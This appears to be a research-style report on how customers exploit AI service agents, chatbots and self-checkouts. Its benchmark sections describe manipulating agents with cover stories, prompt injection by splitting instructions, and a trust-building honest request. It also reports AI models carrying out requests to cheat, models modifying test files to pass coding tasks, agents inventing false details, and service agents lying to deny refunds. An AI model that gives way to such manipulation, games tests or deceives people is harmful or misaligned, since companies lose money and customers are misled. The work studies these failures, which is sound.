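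The experiment involved 1,152 students in China, half of whom knew whether their partners were humans or machines. They played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and each player sent two messages before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Both players received 70 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 80 and the cooperator 10.

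Students who knew they were playing the fair version of the machine partner cooperated about as much as those playing other humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative version and nearly one standard deviation less with the selfish version. The cooperative version almost always cooperated and never broke a promise, so students who defected against it were exploiting it for an extra ten points, worth 0.6 yuan. They also rated it as less intelligent than a human.

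Students nominally had a new partner in each round, but all the machine partners a student met followed the same instructions. After a few rounds with the cooperative version, a student could work out that the next partner would cooperate too. Customers can learn about a company's AI in the same way, since what works in one conversation will often work in the next.

Students still broke promises to the fair version more often than promises to other students. Total cooperation was nonetheless level, probably because the fair version got its partners to agree to cooperate in 87.5% of conversations, a higher rate than between humans.

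Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated more with machines that occasionally broke promises than with machines that never did. This correlation doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation. The fair version usually defected to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than its partner, so students may have been responding to its caution.

### A service that always says yes

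These experiments give companies little reason to expect that customers will repay a generous AI with honesty. Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 experiments, said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if people realise a robot "will be cooperative no matter what", they will use it for their own ends. The payoffs against GPT-5.2 suggest that customers would change their minds if they expected worse treatment after taking advantage once.

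That is hard to arrange in customer service. A player in a game can defect at any time, but a company usually can't refuse a refund it has promised, and it may owe one even to a customer who behaved badly last time. It has more freedom over favours, such as goodwill credits or waiving a return, and could base these on a customer's record. But it would then sometimes refuse honest customers who had received several bad deliveries.

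Laboratory games probably overstate how readily customers would cheat in one respect, because the rules allow defection and a player who takes all the points has neither lied nor stolen. A customer who falsely claims that a vase arrived broken to get a refund has lied, and may worry about losing their account. Haggling over a discount is closer to the games, because asking for more is allowed and doesn't require lying. On this evidence, people may well bargain harder with a company's AI than with its staff.

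In another respect, the games may understate the problem. The games described here lasted a few dozen rounds at most, which limited how much players could learn about the machine. Unlike players, who are told exactly what each choice pays, a customer starts out not knowing what an AI service agent will grant. But the customer can keep asking for as long as the agent answers, and can tell other people what worked.

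Habits that customers form with machines may also affect the remaining staff. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people, in which interacting with bots influenced how people later treated other humans.

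## How customers exploit AI service agents

The partners in those games could do little more than cooperate, defect or make an offer. An AI service agent works from a company's written policy, looks up customers' records and can send money, so a dishonest customer has more ways to profit from it.

### One refund request

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI service agents in a mock online shop. Each agent has a policy, a database of customers and orders, and 33 tools, which are commands it can issue to other software, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. The customer sees only the agent's replies, and the agent can issue several commands between replies.

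Say a customer of a shop like this writes that a €45 vase arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number, checks that the order belongs to the customer and finds the delivery date. It then compares the case with the policy, which might allow refunds for breakages within 14 days and require a photo only above €50. If everything fits, the agent issues the refund command without any employee seeing the request. The payment system then returns €45 to the customer's card, and the agent confirms this in its reply.

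The records include the customer's purchase of the vase and its delivery date, but not its condition on arrival. A customer with an intact vase can therefore get €45 by falsely claiming it was damaged, even from an agent that follows its policy perfectly. An employee with the same policy would also have to pay, unless they had grounds for suspicion and permission to act on them. For a claim above €50, the customer would also need to forge a photo.

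Customers can also use false claims to qualify for an exception. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes a passenger who wants a cancellation that the airline's rules don't allow. The passenger says they bought insurance, gives a medical reason and avoids mentioning that the ticket is basic economy. The agent could look up the insurance and the ticket type, but it may rely on the passenger's account instead.

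If the agent refuses, the customer can plead or bargain. The agent tends to give a reason each time it refuses, and the customer can answer that reason in the next message. An agent may also keep replying for as long as the customer keeps writing, while an employee has other customers waiting and can end an unproductive call.

Customers can also claim authority they don't have, for example by saying that a manager has already approved the refund or that they are writing for the relative who owns the account. An employee could ask the manager, but an AI agent may have only the records, which the customer can say are out of date.

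Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not give. It can work because the company's policy and the customer's messages both reach the model as text, and models don't reliably put the policy first. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 attack scripts on five models across ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The technique that worked most consistently was splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces and having the model combine them. Zhang scored only each model's first reply and gave the models no tools, so the test measured what a chatbot would agree to, which can be more than an agent would pay out.

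Even a customer who is owed a refund can cheat in how they try to receive it. In one scenario from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, the customer tries to have the money sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires.

Agents that remember past cases can also learn bad rules. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes how an agent might grant a few small refunds to save time and then treat this as a general rule, so each successful false claim makes the next one easier. Memory can also hurt honest customers. In another of the paper's examples, an agent picks up a forum rumour about people who return a lot of goods, then automatically declines certain refunds for any account with a return rate above 15%.

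### Free retries

A customer whose request fails can usually open a new chat and try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for an honest shopper's mistakes in a basket. For an agent that refuses 97% of dishonest requests, p is 3%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
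| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

For a €50 refund, each attempt is worth €1.50 on average. If a chat takes five minutes and a refusal carries no penalty, a customer can expect to make €18 an hour, which is enough to tempt some people.

Repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. Nakash and colleagues had a language model play an airline customer making 20 requests that broke the rules, and ran each request four times against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the customer used no particular strategy, 42.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 89% of the requests should have succeeded at least once in four tries, but only 60% did. Those 12 requests succeeded about 71% of the time, while the other eight failed all four times.

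The 78% is a worst case because it assumes that each attempt has an independent 3% chance of working. If an agent's 3% average instead came from 3% of requests that always work and 97% that never do, repeating the same request 50 times would still give the customer only a 3% chance. The customer would do better to change the story each time or find out what has worked for someone else.

Some call-centre employees are stricter than others, so a caller who is refused can ring back and hope for someone more lenient. Repeated attempts may therefore work better on a call centre than on an AI agent that runs one model with one policy. Shared tricks may work better on the agent, because a story that reliably gets past it will work for everyone who reads about it, while a story that fools one employee may fail with the next.

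### How often current models break the rules

In the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a version of GPT-5.6 played the customer without seeing the shop's policy. In the main test, it had a cover story and a list of tactics, and it changed its approach whenever the agent resisted. In a comparison test, it improvised with only a goal and the relevant facts. In a third test, it made an unrelated honest request before the dishonest one. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent failed.

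| Model acting as the agent | Customer improvises | Story and tactics | Story and tactics after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |
| Average | 20% | 39% | 56% |

These rates include more than successful fraud. An agent failed if it took a forbidden action, but also if it resisted the attack and then didn't complete a legitimate alternative. The simulated customer asked for that alternative after running out of tactics, and an agent that refused it as another cheat would fail. The agents also faced only 17 different situations. The researchers made nine versions of each by changing names, order numbers and similar details, so many of the 153 attacks in the main test differ only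 in those details.

Making an honest request before an attack raises the failure rate, which is the most worrying result for a company because it takes the customer so little effort. In one example, the customer asks the shop to let a registered person collect an order, which the policy allows, and then asks for a gift-card balance to go to a new email address. The longer conversation doesn't seem to explain the extra failures. When the researchers spread the ordinary attack over more messages, two of the models failed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% after an honest request. Sending the policy again just before the attack didn't help. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust built by the first request, although the tests don't show what changes inside the model.

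Familiarity may make customers more honest with people but only make AI agents easier to fool. In the Tel Aviv delivery experiment, long-standing customers were more honest with the shop.

Rules that an agent can check with a tool seem easier to enforce than rules about a customer's circumstances, at least in tests of older models. Nakash and colleagues also tested a retail agent that had to verify the customer's identity before acting. Against a customer who knew the policy and planned around it, GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 70% for the airline's rules. When each request was tried four times, GPT-4o broke the rule at least once on two of the 30 requests (6.7%). Qwen2.5, the weakest model tested, broke it in 31.7% of single attempts.

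All these tests cover ordinary cheating incompletely. In the mock shop, every attack aimed at something the policy explicitly banned, so a customer who falsely claims that a vase is broken and gets the refund the policy allows for broken vases would not count as an attack. Unlike real customers, the simulated ones also never got bored or embarrassed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may resist attacks better.

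### What customers have done so far

Public reports describe only a few cases, and in those below, the customers who tried to trick a chatbot ended up with nothing.

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for help on a Reddit legal-advice forum. A customer had spent an hour persuading the company's chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it, as Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The discount rose from 25% to 80% on an order worth £8,000, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. The owner said the customer first got the chatbot to show how good it was at percentages, then moved on to discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed.

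The website rejected the discount code the chatbot had produced. The customer then paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. The whole story comes from the owner, who posted under a pseudonym.

That chatbot was meant to answer questions and had no access to the discount system, so it could only make up a code that didn't work. An AI service agent with a discount tool might have created a valid one. The owner also had time to notice because the goods had not yet left, whereas a supermarket doesn't have that time when a customer walks out with unscanned items.

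An earlier case had the same weakness. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell a large new SUV for one dollar, and posted the exchange online. The dealership did not sell the car at that price, and the chatbot could not make a sale itself.

Pranks on AI drive-through ordering have drawn a larger audience. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes a clip in which a customer seemingly crashed the system by ordering 18,000 waters. According to BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks*, the order failed and an employee took over. Taco Bell had not really removed its staff, since employees monitored nearly every order and were ready to step in, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI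 at the Drive-Thru* (2025). Taco Bell said at the time that the system had processed two million orders, so even a hundred such pranks would have been one order in 20,000.

Customers can also use an absurd order to reach a human employee. *Man Goes To Wendy's. Then He Orders 10,000 Cups Of Water* (Bjella, 2026) describes a customer who got past the AI this way. The article shares the method with readers, but the restaurant loses only a little time when someone uses it.

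Fast-food chains have kept expanding AI ordering despite the pranks. Taco Bell had it at more than 890 restaurants by July 2026, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). At Checkers & Rally's, AI now takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the number that need help from the crew has halved since January, according to *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026). That drop suggests the system is making fewer mistakes, but it is little evidence about abuse, since a customer who tricks the AI may never need the crew.

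Driverless taxis remove an employee who used to sit within a metre of the customer for the whole journey. Pappas (2026), in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*, reports that Tesla is looking for ways to keep the cabins clean. No operator appears to have published how often passengers misuse its cars, or how this compares with taxis that have drivers. OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026) reports nearly 100 emergency welfare checks in Austin on passengers who were asleep or unresponsive. These passengers weren't cheating anyone, but a driver would have woken most of them.

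Robotaxi operators know who was in the car, and they use this to charge passengers for messes. Tesla charges $50 for a moderate mess and $150 for smoking or biological waste, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Waymo charges $50 if passengers report their own mess and $100 for a first mess that they don't report. A passenger who cares only about the money should therefore report the mess if they think Waymo is more likely than not to trace it to them. Regular users have more at stake, because repeated violations can also affect their account.

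### When a company has to keep its chatbot's promise

In the best-known legal case about a customer-service chatbot, an honest customer relied on wrong information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot, which told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) explains that the airline had no such policy and refused his claim. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay.

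Air Canada lost on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to give the customer accurate information. The ruling is therefore of little help to customers who push a chatbot into saying something they know is false.

Customers who want to enforce a deal may rely on the legal doctrine of apparent authority. Someone who acts for a company has actual authority to do what the company has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe it has permitted. For example, a shop that puts a person in uniform behind the counter may have to honour a discount that person had no right to give.

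Hinojosa argues that the same should apply to a company-branded chatbot in an official customer-service channel. The company chose to use the chatbot and can supervise it, while the customer can't tell which promises it is allowed to make. Hinojosa would not let companies avoid liability through a standard disclaimer. Critics reply that this liability would slow adoption of new technology, and Hinojosa answers that innovation which depends on passing costs to consumers doesn't deserve the subsidy.

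The British customer's case looks much weaker on this test than that of Moffatt, who asked a question and got a plausible answer. A customer who spent an hour pushing a discount up to 80% and then saw the checkout reject the code would struggle to argue that they had no reason to doubt the offer.

However, customers can sometimes reasonably believe that a chatbot can bargain. By 2024 a company called Nibble had sold a haggling chatbot to more than 200 sellers, according to Fortune (2024). Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* quotes a shopper who used it to get a dress from the fashion retailer Oh Polly for £98 instead of £150. Customers who have haggled with one shop's chatbot may try it at another in good faith, and a court would have to decide how large a discount they could reasonably have believed was real.

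A company may also end up paying for a chatbot's mistake when the law doesn't require it to. In 2026, a chatbot at BMW Toronto offered Zack Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his car (Carscoops, *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, 2026). The chatbot had wrongly used the balance of his loan as the purchase price, which should have been closer to $20,000. Giacomelli thought he was texting an employee. The dealer withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after CBC News got in touch.

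The UCDA, a Canadian association of used-car dealers, believes that no enforceable contract existed, because the customer made a higher counteroffer instead of accepting. The UCDA represents dealers, so it is not neutral, but if it is right, the dealer lost $7,000 because of bad publicity and would not have lost it in court.

### Does the self-checkout evidence carry over?

One argument for expecting losses to rise when AI agents replace service staff is that they rise when machines replace cashiers. This argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

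Using self-checkout losses to predict refund losses from AI agents assumes that shops lose more because customers behave worse without a cashier. But some of the extra loss at self-checkouts comes from scanning mistakes, which have no close equivalent with an agent because the customer doesn't keep the company's records. The estimated rise in shrinkage of a fifth to a third is therefore not a forecast for refunds, even if the comparison otherwise holds.

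It also assumes that the agent replaces a person. Many companies already took refund requests through online forms, and the Zurich coin-toss results suggest that replacing a form with an agent may have little effect on cheating. A company that replaces its call centre with an agent has more reason to expect cheating to increase.

The argument also assumes that customers treat the agent as a machine. Giacomelli didn't know he was dealing with one, and someone who believes an employee is reading their messages may still worry about looking dishonest. BMW Toronto now says it will tell customers when they are talking to AI, which is fairer to them but could remove some of this restraint. Even when people know, a machine that converses may have a different effect from a silent till. Students who chatted with GPT-5.2 before playing a game cooperated with it at least as much as with other students.

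Cheating an AI agent is in some respects easier than cheating a self-checkout till, and the argument is weakest where it assumes the two are equally easy. At a till, a customer has to take the goods, because the machine has no discretion to give them away. An agent with discretion can be persuaded to hand over goods or a goodwill credit, for example by an appeal to sympathy. A customer who is refused can try again from home, and a trick that works can spread to thousands of people in a day.

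In other respects, cheating an AI service agent is harder than cheating a self-checkout. A shopper at a self-checkout can pay in cash or leave without giving a name, but a customer asking for a refund usually has an account, an address and a purchase history. The customer's claims are also recorded in writing. A shopper caught with an unscanned item can say they thought they had scanned it, but a customer whose transcripts show three different stories about the same item will find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

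Accounts matter most for retries. Suppose that each attempt still has a 3% chance of success, but that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account blocked. The customer's chance of ever succeeding is then

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 38%,

however long they keep trying. Without the risk of a block, they would almost certainly succeed in the end. The protection disappears if the customer can easily open another account, or if the company stores the transcripts and never looks at them.

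An agent can use records to check whether a parcel arrived, whether a passenger bought insurance and who owns a gift card, but not whether the soup was cold. Agents are probably less exposed to cheating than self-checkouts when the records settle the question, and more exposed when the company has told them to accept the customer's account or to use their judgement.

The amount lost also depends on how often customers try to cheat and how often they succeed. For example, if 2% of refund requests to human staff were dishonest and staff granted half of those, ten of every 1,000 requests would end in a wrongful refund. If an AI agent attracted twice as many dishonest requests but granted only a quarter of them, the result would still be ten.

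Most of the evidence that customers try to exploit AI agents more than human staff comes from the experiments on honesty and cooperation, and most of those used small stakes, imagined encounters or very simple machines. No company appears to have published what share of the requests to its AI agent are dishonest, or what the share was when staff handled them. Viral cases don't show how common these attempts are, because people post the ones that worked or were funny.

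The evidence on how often AI agents give in to manipulation comes from simulated customers. The agents failed 39% of the time on average, but none of the three benchmarks ran the same scripts on call-centre workers, who might do better or worse. Replacing staff also removes the losses from sweethearting, so a company may lose less to employees colluding with customers even if it loses more to customers who persuade the agent.

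## Customers who lie through an AI of their own

Customers can also have their own AI do the persuading. Someone who wants €45 back for an intact vase might tell an assistant to get a refund and let it write the complaint, supply a photo and answer the shop's questions. If the shop uses an AI service agent too, no person takes part in the conversation. In the Zurich coin-toss experiments, people lied less when another person heard them. A customer with an assistant doesn't have to tell the lie to another person, and may not even have to put it into words.

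### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people in the United States earned one cent for each point they reported over ten die rolls. The rolls appeared on a screen and added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group entered the numbers themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

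| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Wrote down what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Program with training examples | Picked an honest, a partly honest or a dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| Program with a broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

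The shares were nearly the same in a second experiment with 801 people, in which those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, whichever kind of instruction it took, so people weren't more likely to choose it when it made cheating easier.

Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the training examples tempt people because they can get a dishonest result without spelling it out. That can't explain why honesty also fell when people gave explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected. Perhaps setting a rule for what to report if a three comes up feels less like lying than seeing a three and typing a six.

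Fewer people probably set out to lie than the 12% to 16% honesty rate suggests. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have produced a rate of 14%. If the positions were evenly spaced, someone one notch away from accuracy was asking for about four extra cents. But the choices weren't random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce.

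Most customers would type a request instead of setting a dial. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a chatbot and a human helper. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. People did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than the human. The researchers repeated the test with income people had earned in a sorting task, taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. People wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and the human 85.0%. Scientific American quotes one instruction to the AI: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

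The 25% figure is therefore a better guide than the 85% figure for a customer typing to an assistant. An app that offered only a slider from "fair" to "maximum refund" would be more like the dial.

### Helpers that refuse

The larger difference was in how often the helpers complied. Human helpers earned a bonus for reporting what the other person wanted, but only 42% complied with requests to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, compared with 93% for GPT-4. With the tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

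In the die-roll experiment, 55 of the 390 people asked the chatbot to cheat fully. At that rate, 1,000 people would make 141 such requests. Human helpers would carry out 59 of them and GPT-4 would carry out 131, so switching from human helpers to GPT-4 would more than double the number of fully dishonest reports without anyone becoming less honest. This matters most where people already act through someone else, such as a tax adviser. Few customers ever hired a person to claim a refund on a vase, so an AI making that claim would rarely replace a human who might have refused.

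Köbis and colleagues also tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. With any of these six versions, GPT-4, the oldest model, usually stopped complying with requests to cheat. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly went on cheating at the die rolls unless the ban came at the end of the user's request, where a dishonest customer would never put it. A company could print the ban on its claim form for the customer's AI to read, but nobody tested a warning from the company.

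All four models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. Related tests suggest that the result would depend heavily on the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, and told them not to modify the file containing the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In *CheatBench* (2026), adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" to the task could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. No user asked these models to cheat, so the tests don't show which of them would refuse a customer who asked for a lie.

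Dishonest users may also leave a strict assistant for a more lenient one. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose a helper based on its past reports, people preferred dishonest helpers, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

A customer can also use AI to fake evidence. Many payments now depend on a picture of something the payer never sees. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists cheques, expense receipts and damaged cars as examples.

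The most detailed account comes from China, where online shopping platforms often refund customers without asking for the goods back. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. The interviewees described faked pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and a phone case snapped neatly in half. One merchant found that someone had used a single altered photo to claim compensation from four shops. Platforms approve some requests automatically, including, according to one platform worker, basically all refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3).

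Merchants respond by asking for a video or for photos from several angles, which are harder to fake consistently, but customers mostly decline to film themselves opening the parcel. Checking can also cost more than the product is worth. The interviews can't show how common the fakes are, because the researchers looked for people who had dealt with refund fraud, and merchants often can't tell whether AI made a picture. The fraud also doesn't require AI, since some customers ripped the clothes or broke the mirror themselves.

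People are poor at spotting AI-generated photos. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people a mix of real and AI-generated photos of the kind that turn up in disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The participants judged 64.8% correctly, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. They also rejected 35.8% of the real photos, including about half of the real receipts.

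Suppose a claims handler with the same error rates sees 1,000 photos, of which 20 are fake. The handler catches 13 of the fakes and rejects 351 genuine photos, so 27 of every 28 rejected customers are honest. The four AI models in the study never rejected a real photo, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Real claims handlers might do better or worse. Participants knew that some pictures were fake, and half of the pictures they saw were, which probably made them more suspicious than someone at work would be. But they couldn't zoom in. The fakes were also entirely generated, whereas many of those the Chinese merchants described were edits of real photos.

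### What insurers have counted

The Association of British Insurers' total for detected fraud doesn't separate out claims with AI-made evidence. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025) reports that the association counted 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, worth £1.16 billion. The number of claims rose 12% from 2023 but their total value rose only 2%, so the average claim fell from about £12,900 to £11,800. That would fit a rise in small-scale cheating, with or without AI. According to Insurance Times, these were still the latest full-year figures in June 2026, so they don't reflect any use of image generators released after 2024.

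Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025 and reports a growing number with AI-generated images, without saying how many. In *The White Lie Effect*, Admiral reports that the fraud it detected rose by 71% in 2025, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million, and credits part of the rise to better detection. If Admiral went from catching 40% of fraud to catching 50%, for example, fraud itself would have risen by just over a third. Neither insurer's total includes the claims it paid because the fakes were convincing.

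Admiral's examples also suggest that old methods still work. One customer used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged, but others used Photoshop or sent in photos of broken luggage they had found online.

In the *State of Insurance Fraud Study* by Verisk (2026), which sells fraud-detection tools to insurers, one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim photo or document. Among Generation Z, 55% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a "small, rule-bending edit", compared with 12% of baby boomers. These answers were hypothetical, and a small edit might mean brightening a dark photo of real damage. In its own survey, Admiral asked people what they had done, and 13% admitted inflating a claim.

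### Whether dishonesty is leaving the shop

If cheating from home is getting easier, some people who used to steal in shops might switch. The US National Retail Federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026) seems to offer evidence of this. It reports that in 2025 shoplifting incidents fell by 12.4%, while 69% of retailers saw more phone scams, 51% more loyalty-scheme fraud and 42% more gift-card theft or fraud.

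The first set of figures measures the change in the number of incidents, while the second measures the share of companies that saw any increase. A retailer whose shoplifting fell from 10,000 incidents to 8,760 and whose phone scams rose from 10 to 15 would count towards both trends, but scams could have replaced at most five of the 1,240 thefts that no longer happened.

Even if the figures had matched, the survey couldn't have shown that the same people had switched, because security executives at 66 companies were asked about their losses, not about who caused them. Phone scams are usually run by strangers, not by the shoppers who leave cheese unscanned. Those shoppers would most likely switch to false refund claims, for which the announcement gives no figure. Not all theft in shops was falling either, since 37% of retailers saw more people walk or push a trolley out without paying.

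Shoplifting could have fallen for other reasons. The federation credits security technology and staff training, although the survey's sponsor, Sensormatic Solutions, sells security technology. The fall follows an 18% rise in the previous year's survey, according to Chain Store Age. If the two surveys are comparable, shoplifting in 2025 was still about 3% above its 2023 level. The federation's account of organised crime also deserves some caution, because the federation had to withdraw an estimate of those losses in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that an analyst had wrongly linked the federation's survey to a $45 billion figure that seems to have covered missing stock of every kind.

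### When an AI deals with an AI

AI agents can already trade for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. Anthropic also ran three additional parallel versions of the market, two of which used a weaker model for some employees. Across all four versions, the stronger model sold the same item for about $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, but people with the weaker model didn't notice the disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a customer may gain more from a better model than from aggressive instructions.

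Delegating can also cost the customer money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers over real consumer products. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises that study, saying that results differed greatly between models and included some overspending and unreasonable deals.

Project Deal is weak evidence about cheating, because the traders were colleagues who later met to hand over the goods. The mock-shop tests of AI service agents are stronger evidence, because a language model played the dishonest customer. They are a better guide to AI customers than to human ones, although an ordinary assistant might refuse to act dishonestly for a customer.

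| Restraint on lying | What remains when both sides use AI |
|---|---|
| Image cost | Little, unless an employee reviews the case |
| Guilt | Some, if the customer knows about the lie |
| A helper's refusal | Depends on the model, which the customer chooses |
| Effort | Almost nothing |
| Risk of being caught | Mostly intact, if the company knows who the customer is |

Effort limits how often people try. A customer may tire of asking for refunds, but an AI assistant can keep asking for hours. Blocking the account still stops the assistant, however fast it makes requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a seller will need to know who is behind an AI buyer, or who guarantees its payments, just as with a human buyer.

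It also points out that a bank or card company can often reverse a payment if the customer believes the AI acted outside its authority. These reversals protect people from faulty assistants, but also give dishonest customers a new excuse. "My assistant did it" is as hard to disprove as "I thought I had scanned that", unless the company can see what the customer told the assistant to do.

Sometimes a customer who blames the AI for a false claim will be telling the truth. One AI agent in Project Deal apologised for a slow reply by saying life had been busy since it moved into a new place. An assistant that invented a detail like that in a refund request would make a false claim on behalf of an honest customer, who might never read the request.

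The company's AI may not be honest either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested service agents that had a business reason to deny customers what they were owed but were not told to lie. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied in most kinds of business, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro lied in many. Customers who have dealt with an agent that lies may feel entitled to have their own AI lie in return.

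## Checks, prompts and barriers at unstaffed tills

Supermarkets have spent decades trying to keep customers honest without cashiers, so they have more evidence on safeguards than companies with AI agents do. In the choice model, a shop can raise p, the chance of a challenge, or s, the discomfort a customer feels about cheating even if nobody notices. Scales, cameras and audits mostly raise p, while cartoon faces and requests to be honest are meant to raise s. The model leaves out honest mistakes, but helping customers avoid them may matter just as much to a shop's losses.

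### Scales and cameras

ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout* explains that the scale under the bags compares the weight of the bagged goods with the total listed weight of the scanned items. If a customer scans a 500-gram jar of jam and bags it with 250 grams of unscanned cheese, the bagged goods weigh 250 grams too much and the machine raises an alert. It raises the same alert if the manufacturer has switched to a heavier jar and nobody has updated the listed weight. A customer can avoid the alert by using the barcode of a cheap bottle of wine to buy an expensive one that weighs the same.

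At the chain that had machines with and without scales, shops without scales lost about 60% more than shops with scales, though only 32 shops had none. Even so, three of the 13 retailers in the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss had switched their scales off, mainly because the alerts annoyed customers. One interviewee warned that shops would find it hard to switch the scales back on.

Other retailers compromised. One set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, and reported happier customers and no big increase in losses. But that setting lets every customer take one unscanned item per visit without triggering an alert, and losses could grow as regular customers find out. Another retailer turned the scales off at peak times, which removes the check when attendants are busiest. In *Dishonesty and Social Presence in Retail* (Siebenaler, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Abertay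 University in Scotland, self-checkout staff and security guards said that more theft happened when the shop was busy.

Cameras above the till can track each product as it passes over or around the scanner, while software checks for a matching entry in the till record. If there isn't one, the system alerts an attendant or prompts the customer to rescan the item. It can also filter alerts from the scale so that staff deal only with those that look real. According to ECR Retail Loss, early versions missed many items and raised many false alarms, and suppliers say newer ones are much more accurate.

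Product recognition is meant to catch customers who weigh grapes but pay for onions. The software only needs to judge whether the item on the scale looks like the onions the customer selected, rather than identify it from among as many as 50,000 products. Some systems go further and choose the product themselves. The New Daily's *Checkout cheaters watched by computer avatar less likely to steal, study shows* describes an Australian trial of a camera that could tell a red gala apple from a more expensive jazz apple.

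Most missed-scan detection isn't designed to catch customers who leave without paying, according to Convenience Store, and some retailers expect customers to adapt to the cameras. Customers may switch barcodes, stack products so that one hides another, or find ways to make a payment fail. A shop whose cameras detect fewer missed scans therefore needs to check whether its total losses have also fallen.

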